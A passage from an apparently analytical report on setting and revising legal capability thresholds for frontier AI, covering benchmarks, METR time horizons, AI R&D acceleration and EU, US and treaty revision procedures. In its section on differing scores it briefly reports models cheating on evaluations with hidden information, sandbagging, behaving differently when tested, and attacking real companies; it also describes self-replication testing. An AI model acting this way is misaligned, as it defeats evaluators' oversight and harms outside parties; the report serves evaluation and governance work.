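Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to review the benchmarks, the reference model and the testing instructions every six months. Their own example shows why. In May 2025, they thought HumanEval might already be saturated and expected MMLU-Pro to follow soon. By July, they considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference model than GPT-4o.

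Results on a harder test give a rough idea of how far models have advanced since then. According to SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026), GPT-4o scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 specialist questions, and o1 scored 8%. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were scoring roughly 40–50%. The early scores are low partly because the organisers removed every question that a leading model had answered correctly. But newer generations have come out since February, so a threshold set at GPT-4o's level would now cover many models far below the frontier.

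Choosing a more capable reference model while keeping the same questions would not help for long, because a model with perfect results on all four benchmarks would score 4.90. Models that get 95% and 97% on every benchmark would score 4.39 and 4.60, and a few wrongly marked answers could account for the difference. The regulator would have to bring in harder benchmarks and recalculate the weights, so old and new scores would no longer be comparable. Developers could plan for a rising threshold, but changing its units twice a year would make that hard.

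### Measuring autonomy by the length of tasks

The annex leaves out the two agent benchmarks, so its scores don't reflect how well a model works without help. METR's time horizon comes closer to measuring this. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it.

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

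chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. A task of length *h* gives the agent an even chance.

Suppose *h* is 20 hours and, for simplicity, *k* is 1. The agent's horizon is then 5 hours at 80% success and 12 minutes at 99%. A statute that mentioned a "20-hour time horizon" without a success rate would therefore be nearly meaningless.

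The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, and an agent's results on a single task are often consistent. One agent using GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

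Measured horizons have grown very fast, and so has their uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because when a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its limit lies. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A month earlier, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) had suggested that the chart might soon be obsolete.

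METR has since extended the suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and also conclude that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, and progress on some capabilities is still exponential. Models did much worse when the work required judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

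Longer tasks solve only one of the problems with the estimates. METR (2026) listed the main sources of error in March, when the suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The choice of tasks alone could often shift a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) shows that horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 if these times had a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28–47%.

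The same analysis found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% however one handles the human times. An error that affects every model equally doesn't change the trend, so forecasters can tolerate it, but it matters to a legislator, who needs to know whether a particular model is above 24 hours.

Equal multiples of an AI system's time horizon don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that tightened duties each time the horizon doubled would do so after very unequal gains in ability.

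### Benchmark tasks and real work

Unlike most professional work, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so that software can mark them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed tasks given to them by the company's own researchers. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. On this evidence, the 50% horizon for research at OpenAI is perhaps two or three hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

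Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that benchmark horizons are badly misleading. It puts the 80% horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of that gap is expected, because METR's human testers are new to each task and, according to Naam, can take up to ten times as long as someone who knows the code. Naam also compares the companies' data with horizons extrapolated from a general capability index, which adds more estimation. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is still too large for lawmakers to ignore. A statute that set its threshold at "tasks that would take a person 24 hours" would have to specify which person and whose tasks, because the same model could exceed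 the threshold on a benchmark and fall far short of it in an office.

A regulator concerned with danger might still prefer the benchmark, because a cyberattack resembles METR's tasks in that the attacker can usually tell whether it worked.

### Self-replication and automated research

Some autonomous abilities worry researchers more than the ability to complete long programming tasks. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* lists self-replication and acquiring resources among the abilities METR tests. In a self-replication test, evaluators check whether an agent could get a working copy of itself running on other computers without help. Because a full attempt on the open internet would be reckless, they usually test stages separately, such as obtaining computing power, starting a copy and keeping it running.

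Results for separate stages are hard to turn into a yes or no on whether a model meets a legal threshold. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time at each of four stages, and the stages are independent, it completes the whole chain about 41% of the time (0.8^4). That rate would be higher if the agent could notice a failure and retry, and lower if it met an obstacle the evaluators left out.

Researchers have tried several ways to measure how far AI can automate AI research. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of the two models, but the study was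 a pilot with one task and had no group working without AI.

METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI agent improves something more cheaply than people would. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spend roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved the record by 1% and 1.5%. Money is a convenient unit for a law, but METR considers the $2,500 figure very uncertain, and the horizon would change with chip prices and wages.

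### The companies' own thresholds

AI developers already use thresholds for AI-led research in their safety policies. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez paraphrases Anthropic's threshold as the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is when AI helps to build its more capable successors.) By the time it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development.

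The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two such thresholds. A model reached the lower one if, compared with 2024, it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The higher one was full automation of AI research. One sign would be developing new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024, sustained over several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework likewise separated models that had substantially accelerated AI progress from models that could fully replace any Google team working on AI, at similar cost.

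All three companies' thresholds refer to effects on research as well as test scores. That brings the thresholds closer to what people fear, but running a benchmark is not enough to tell whether a new model meets them. Someone has to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without the model.

In 2026 the companies began to publish more evidence for such estimates. OpenAI released figures on its researchers' use of agents in September and updated them in November, and according to Naam, Google published a similar chart. OpenAI also wants the law to require AI laboratories to track and report indicators of self-improvement. Anthropic stated in August that its models had not reached its threshold, and gave METR access to internal data so that METR could check this.

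The result was almost exactly at the threshold. METR compared the recent rate of improvement in Anthropic's models with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on the company's own capability index has been 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

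Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on how one reads the threshold. Cotra believes it has, according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But the threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, and METR attributes only about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Counting 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which is below the threshold. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, while METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain much of it. The baseline is also disputable, because METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

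The result also depends on which models are included. An earlier Anthropic document gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. A regulator who looked only at products on sale would have reached a different answer.

Outsiders cannot resolve any of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That concern is fair, but a legal threshold based on secret evidence would be very hard for a court or a competitor to check.

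### Why the same model can get different scores

A capability test can show that a model can do something, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can't, because the evaluators may not have found the right way to ask. DeepSeek-R1's result was an extreme case of weak elicitation. More often the effect is gradual. METR first tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software and tools that suit it, and fixes spurious failures before the real test. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. A regulator that gave every model the same basic tools would save time but underestimate some models.

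Hobbhahn and colleagues accept testing models with modest tools (a command line, Python and an editor) because they only need to compare models. That is reasonable for a threshold tied to a reference model, but not for a fixed threshold such as 24 hours, because better tools could put a model over the threshold without any change to its weights.

Developers may also prefer a low score. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider that a developer could train the model to do worse on the chosen benchmarks or test it half-heartedly. They would ban training on the test questions to change the result, check the scores for suspicious patterns, and use the regulator's result if the regulator gets much better performance with the developer's stated methods. They also expect companies to avoid low scores to protect their reputation. That incentive is weak for a research model that no customer will see, such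 as OpenAI's model in the Hugging Face attack.

A model can also distort a test by cheating. Business Standard reports that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on hard evaluations by using hidden information. METR uses software to look for such runs and then has people review them. But counting a cheated run as a failure leaves open whether the model could have done the task without cheating, and counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it may not have.

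A model that detects it is being tested may hold back or behave better than it otherwise would, so its score may not reflect how it acts outside tests. Models can also mistake a real setting for a test, as when Anthropic's models attacked real companies partly because they took a live network for a simulation. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but a dangerous task realistic enough to fool a frontier model is expensive to build and must be very well contained.

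Even an honest, well-run test leaves open which attempts should count. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96–98% correctly. They reached 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and variants. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between best and consistent performance was about 80 percentage points.

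These failure rates are higher than in everyday use because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong. Most of the remaining errors involved reading images. None of the questions required an agent, but the distinction also applies to agents. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and never corrects itself, it has about a 5% chance of completing 100 steps without an error (0.97^100).

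The law should use different standards for different dangers. Misuse should be judged by a model's best performance, because someone trying to break into a network can try many times and needs to succeed only once. Consistency is the right measure when a hospital lets an agent manage prescriptions, since the hospital needs to know how often it fails. A highly capable but unreliable model could need strict rules for both reasons, yet a threshold based on average success might not cover it.

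### A 24-hour line and a 20-hour model

Suppose a law covers every model with a 50% time horizon above 24 hours. Evaluators test an imaginary model, Cedar, and estimate its horizon at 20 hours, with a 95% interval from 8 to 50 hours. This interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6.

If the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 35% chance that Cedar's true horizon is above 24 hours. The law therefore probably doesn't cover Cedar, but the chance of error is too high to rely on that conclusion. Whether the law covers it depends on choices that can't be derived from the measurement.

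| Rule in the statute | Is Cedar covered? |
|---|---|
| The best estimate is above 24 hours | No, it is 20 |
| The regulator must show that the whole interval is above 24 hours | No, the interval starts at 8 |
| Coverage applies unless the developer shows that the whole interval is below 24 hours | Yes, the interval extends to 50 |
| The best estimate is above 24 hours, counting failed human attempts | Yes, it rises to between 26 and 29 |
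| The 80% horizon is above 24 hours | No, it is about 5 hours if *k* is 1 |

The fourth row uses the 28–47% increase that ErnestScribbler found. A change in how statisticians treat the people who gave up would bring Cedar under the law, even though the model and its answers would not have changed. Such revisions happen. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and updated many of its estimates, and in March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Most of the January changes were within the earlier intervals, but an interval as wide as Cedar's includes values on both sides of the legal threshold.

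With the same relative uncertainty, a developer could prove that its model was below 24 hours only if the best estimate was under 9.6 hours (24 ÷ 2.5), and a regulator could prove that it was above only if the estimate exceeded 60 hours (24 × 2.5). Between those figures, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of uncertainty. If horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America reports for METR's original chart, the best models would take almost 11 months to go from 9.6 to 60 hours. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would take about a year and a half.

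More testing would narrow the interval. Fifty new tasks averaging 40 hours, with three people attempting each, would take 6,000 hours of skilled work. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for its expenditure horizon, that work would cost $900,000, not including the cost of running any AI models. This is a small cost for a frontier developer and could be spread across many models, but evaluators would need new tasks if these leaked into training data.

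The test does settle the easier cases. A model measured at two hours, with the same relative uncertainty, would have a horizon of at most about five hours, so the law would clearly not cover it. Evaluators could rule out most models this way and spend their effort on the few like Cedar.

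## Who should set the threshold, and how should it be revised?

Whether the law covers a model near the threshold, such as Cedar, depends on where the threshold is set and who has to prove what. Both have to be chosen, then revised as models improve. Legislatures and regulators have the authority to do this but often lack the information. Developers know the most about their own models, but they have an obvious interest in which rules are chosen.

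### What experts wanted in 2024

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set thresholds and what the thresholds should look like. They invited 268 people from the expert network of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and 111 AI researchers from outside the network. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 of those invited rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A public consultation with six open questions drew another 45 participants.

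| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be "future-proof" | 1.47 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should both set them | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
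| Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

Respondents clearly rejected thresholds set by companies alone, but only mildly opposed leaving the decision to governments. They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and people affected by the risks. Such a panel can't enact a law, so it would advise a legislature or regulator, which could be required to explain any departure from the advice. The near-zero rating for shared responsibility gives little support to the American state laws, which fix the compute threshold but let large developers define capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks.

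Respondents were less sure about compute. On average, they agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), and they leaned towards using it to pick out systems for further scrutiny (0.68). Private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 on using it to pick out systems, against 0.79 for everyone else. Companies would bear the cost of the scrutiny, which may explain the gap. They may also have seen earlier than others how much they could achieve with less compute.

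The comparison probably rests on very few people. Schuett and colleagues give averages by sector for five statements. The private-sector averages are all multiples of 1/12 and the others are all multiples of 1/33, as you would expect with groups of 12 and 33 people.

In the consultation, 26 of the 45 participants wanted other thresholds alongside compute, and 11 raised autonomy and suggested that evaluators look for abilities such as autonomous replication. So a threshold for autonomy already had some support two years ago.

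The survey has other weaknesses. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask whether thresholds are a good tool, which may have made respondents more likely to accept them. All questions were optional, and the number of answers fell from about 160 at the start to about 113 at the end. "Future-proof" could mean either that a threshold still works as technology changes or that someone updates it often. Schuett and colleagues meant the second, but can't be sure respondents read it that way.

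The answers also date from autumn 2024. Of the five frontier laws now enacted, only the EU's existed then, and nobody had yet seen test agents break into outside companies. Support for outside verification would probably hold in a new survey, but views on compute might change.

### Five ways to write the line

Legislators have tried or proposed several drafting devices, and each goes wrong in its own way.

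| Device | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A number fixed in the statute | 10^26 FLOP in California, New York and Illinois | It ages until the legislature amends it |
| A number an agency may change | The compute figure in the final SB 1047 | The agency may act late, or may lack the power to change the unit as well as the number |
| A comparison with the best current models | "High-impact capabilities" in the EU AI Act | Developers can't be sure of their status without knowing how good their rivals' models are |
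| Case-by-case designation | European Commission decisions under Annex XIII | A regulator must first notice the model and investigate it |
| A presumption the developer can rebut | The EU's treatment of models above 10^25 FLOP | Developers gain by understating what their models can do |

A fixed number is the easiest threshold to defend in court. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that several legal challenges that could defeat an agency's definition can't be brought against one written into a statute.

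A threshold defined by comparison with the best models rises automatically as those models improve, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm. But a model that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus may fall below the threshold once better models appear, even though it is as dangerous as before. A relative threshold therefore suits duties meant to uncover unknown risks in new models, while a fixed capability threshold is better for dangers that evaluators already know how to recognise.

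*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also describes regulating whatever regulators don't yet understand, an approach no frontier law has used. The US Toxic Substances Control Act takes this approach to chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps an inventory of substances made in the country, and a company needs permission to manufacture anything that isn't on it. Similarly, an AI model would leave the frontier category once regulators understood its capabilities and risks well enough. This approach reflects why many people worry about frontier models, but a familiar model can gain new abilities when someone connects it to better tools, whereas a chemical stays the same after it enters the inventory.

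When the Commission designates a model, the duties begin once it informs the developer. The developer may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*, the Commission has appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 experts whose remit includes model classification and who can formally alert it to candidates for designation. Still, a successful new model can gain millions of users during an investigation.

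### How a presumption allocates uncertainty

As in Cedar's case, unclear evidence counts against whoever has the burden of proof. That is the regulator under designation and the developer under a presumption.

The European Commission makes its presumption fairly hard to rebut. A developer has to present its arguments with its notification, which may come before training starts, so it may have to rely on forecasts of benchmark results. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so Alder, at six times that threshold, would have a harder case than a model just above it. Safeguards don't help, because the Commission regards a dangerous model as posing systemic risk even with good safeguards.

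The developer must also keep meeting its duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it tells the developer so. After that, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission may still designate the model later.

Whether this is fair depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a model really belongs in the category, *H* the expected harm from leaving such a model out, and *B* the burden of covering a model that doesn't belong. On average, covering the model does less damage if

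*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which means *p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

If *H* is nine times *B*, the law should cover any model with more than a 10% chance of belonging. If the duties are so heavy that *B* equals *H*, it should cover only models with more than a 50% chance. Suppose ten models sit just above the line and each has an even chance of belonging. A rule that makes the regulator prove its case would leave out all ten, including about five that belong. A presumption would bring in those five along with about five that don't belong, which is clearly better when the duties are light.

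Putting the burden of proof on the developer is also practical, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. If the regulator had to prove its case, it would first have to obtain that evidence from a company with a strong incentive to delay. A presumption gives the company a reason to hand over evidence quickly, but also a reason to be selective about what it submits. The Commission can reverse its decision if it learns that the information was misleading or substantially incomplete.

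A presumption does nothing about models below the line, however, so the number itself still has to be revised.

### The EU's unfinished review

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds, including its compute figure, when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also says the Commission "must" do this when necessary. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10^25 FLOP as an initial threshold meant to single out the most advanced models, at a cost then estimated in the tens of millions of euros per training run.

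The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary law and doesn't require a vote on a new statute. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council of member states have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. Unless both tell the Commission sooner that they won't object, a new threshold adopted today would take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

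The review has been slow. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, while experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision combined with a way to rebut the classification. An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed the review among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

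The threshold appears to be unchanged. The member states' AI Board met on 18 November, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports a review of technological developments and new rules of procedure but no new compute figure. The Scientific Panel met five days later, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The hesitation is understandable, because this year's evidence is mixed. The growing number of models above 10^25 FLOP supports France and Germany's position. But Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, so a tenfold increase would remove the presumption from some of the most capable models on the market. Those models could still meet the capability test, and their developers would then have the same duties. However, the European Commission reads the current rules as requiring developers to notify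 it only when a model meets the compute criteria, so it would have to find the other models itself.

Raising the threshold would thus make it more important for the Commission to designate capable models that fall below it. Yet the February note listed work on the systemic-risk criteria among the items the Commission could set aside, though LexisNexis adds that this may not rule out their adoption in 2026. It would be safer to settle how the Commission will find and designate these models before raising the threshold.

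### Obstacles to updating in the United States

Congress could also let an agency revise the threshold, but federal agencies change rules slowly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the usual procedure, in which the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them, publishes the final rule and then normally waits another 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. Publishing the final rule takes several months to several years from the start of the process. For economically significant rules, a White House office also reviews the costs and benefits, which typically adds several months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a threshold that was right when the agency began would be about 15 times too high after 18 months (6^1.5).

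An agency can get around the delay by skipping steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline in the statute.

The courts are a less predictable obstacle. Until 2024, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and an agency's reading now prevails only if it persuades the judge.

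A dispute about electric motors shows what this could mean for AI. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. The department won in 2011 because the court found the statute ambiguous and the definition reasonable. Today the court would choose the reading it found better, unless Congress had clearly left the definition to the department. An agency that based a new compute threshold on a vague phrase like "frontier model" would also risk a court preferring a different reading.

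Explicit permission solves most of this, but only for the changes it covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical licensing law under which the Commerce Department regularly updates a compute threshold. Ten years later, a new kind of AI reaches the frontier with little compute, and the department adds a capability test. Opponents could then invoke the major questions doctrine, first named by the Supreme Court in 2022, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance. A judge might rule that the law lets the department change the compute threshold but not add a capability test.

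Giving an agency very broad discretion over the threshold raises a constitutional question, because Congress may not delegate its legislative power. The Supreme Court has long required only that a statute contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. In June 2025, the Court applied this test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, rather than the stricter one some lawyers expected, and upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A statute that stated its purpose and listed the factors for the agency to consider would probably pass.

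Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to develop a capability-based definition with the private sector and update it regularly. Companies could ignore the definition unless Congress gave it legal force. The plan also needs a safeguard against the conflicts of interest that worried respondents in Schuett and colleagues' study. The FRONTIER Act's explicit power to raise thresholds would let the Commerce Department exempt models that had fallen behind the frontier, but would not let it lower thresholds when a dangerous ability became cheaper to produce.

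### The computer limits of the 1990s

The United States has tried to keep a computing threshold up to date before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of powerful computers according to their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The Commerce Department's regulations of January 1996 required a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in about 50 countries, including China and Russia. The limit for military buyers was 2,000 MTOPS.

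Ordinary business computers soon approached these limits. President Clinton announced an increase to 12,300 for civilian buyers in July 1999, and further increases brought the limit to 85,000 in January 2001. A year later, President Bush announced a rise to 190,000. The civilian limit had gone up 27-fold in six years, equivalent to doubling about every 15 months.

Export rules are largely exempt from the public-comment procedure because they concern foreign affairs, so the executive branch could change them faster than usual. Congress then slowed the process with Section 1211 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, which required the president to report to Congress and wait 180 days before a higher limit took effect. A later law cut the wait to 60 days.

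These updates did not keep the controls effective. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the Clinton administration kept raising the limit to protect the competitiveness of American manufacturers, and that MTOPS eventually became obsolete as a measure, leaving the controls "ineffective at best" for several years. A buyer could link many cheap computers, each below the limit, into one powerful machine. The Commerce Department replaced MTOPS in 2006.

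Training compute is a close parallel. Industry has a strong interest in raising the threshold, and each increase is evidence that the technology has become common, but not that it has become safe. Like the linked computers, distillation and large groups of agents let small components do what the law expected only from a large one. An agency therefore needs the power both to change the threshold and to replace FLOP with another measure.

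### Changing a number in a treaty

A treaty is harder to revise than a regulation, because an amendment normally binds only governments that ratify it. In the United States, ratifying an amendment usually requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Some older treaties avoid this by having a separate procedure for amending technical details.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 keeps its lists of chemicals in an annex. Under Article XV, one negative vote is enough to block an ordinary amendment, and all the states that voted for it must ratify it. A change to the lists takes an easier route:

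1. A member state proposes the change, and the head of the treaty organisation evaluates it within 60 days.
2. The Executive Council, which has 41 members, has 90 days to recommend approval or rejection.
3. If the council recommends approval and no state objects within 90 days, the change is approved.
4. If a state objects, the conference of all members decides. It needs a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus.
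5. The change normally takes effect for every member 180 days after the organisation announces its approval.

A single objection can therefore delay a change but can't block it. The members first added chemicals to the lists after the 2018 Novichok nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, England. States made proposals that autumn, and the conference approved additions in November 2019. The additions took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal.

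Novichok weapons were still banned during the delay, because Article II covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, listed or not. The lists determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. An AI treaty could similarly use a compute threshold to determine which developers must report and accept inspections, while separately prohibiting certain conduct for all models. If the threshold became outdated, inspection would weaken, but the prohibitions would still cover every model.

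Article XV lets states change most other annex provisions by the easier route only if the change is administrative or technical. Raising a compute threshold tenfold could free whole companies from inspection, so governments would argue about whether this seemingly technical change qualified. The convention avoids that argument for its chemical lists by placing all changes to them under the easier route. An AI treaty should do the same for its compute threshold and the unit used to measure it.

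The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, distinguishes adjustments from amendments. Under Article 2(9), the parties can use an adjustment to tighten the limits on substances the treaty already controls. They try to reach consensus, but as a last resort a two-thirds majority can decide, if it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The adjustment then binds all parties, including those that voted against it, normally six months after official notice.

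The parties used this power in 1990 and 1992 to tighten the limits on the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original text required developed countries to halve their use of these CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and the adjustments required a complete phase-out by 1996. Adding a new group of substances still takes an amendment and ratification. The parties agreed to control hydrofluorocarbons in 2016, for example, but the United States didn't ratify the amendment until 2022. If an AI treaty copied this division, governments could vote to change the compute threshold from 10^25 to another figure, but replacing compute with a capability test might require each of them to ratify the change.

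Under the protocol's original 1987 voting rule, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. An AI treaty could use computing capacity instead of consumption. That would reassure the countries with the most to lose from being outvoted, but it would give a veto to any country with more than half of the capacity.

Both treaties are slow to change compared with the pace of AI. The Montreal Protocol requires six months' notice of a proposed adjustment and normally another six months before it takes effect. The easier route in the Chemical Weapons Convention also takes up to about a year, even when nobody objects. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels must assess the science at least every four years. At the sixfold annual rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to a sixth in one year and by a factor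 of about 1,300 in four. An AI treaty would need annual reviews and much shorter waiting periods, or an initial threshold low enough to remain useful while governments deliberate.

Even a binding change may not automatically apply to developers. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a US federal appeals court held that decisions made by the Montreal Protocol's parties after ratification were not law that American courts could enforce. The case concerned exemptions for a pesticide, not adjustments. Congress had already covered those in section 606 of the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA to speed up its own phase-out if the protocol's schedule becomes stricter. An AI treaty with a revisable threshold would need a similar clause in American law, or the United States could be bound by a new figure while its developers were still following the old one.

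## What must developers of frontier models already do?

Frontier laws in the EU and the American states mostly require a developer to assess its model's risks, tell regulators or the public what it found, and report serious incidents quickly. A developer that ignores these duties risks a fine and, in the EU, an order to take the model off the market. None of these laws requires a regulator's approval before a developer trains or releases a model.

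Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. Developers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

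The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that refuses must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means.

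### Before and during training

The EU's duties can begin while a model is still being trained. Under the Code, a developer must finish a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model will cross the compute threshold, and at least two weeks before release. If Alder's owner realised on 1 March that the model would cross the threshold, it would have to notify the Commission by 15 March and finish the framework by 12 April, even if training continued into the summer.

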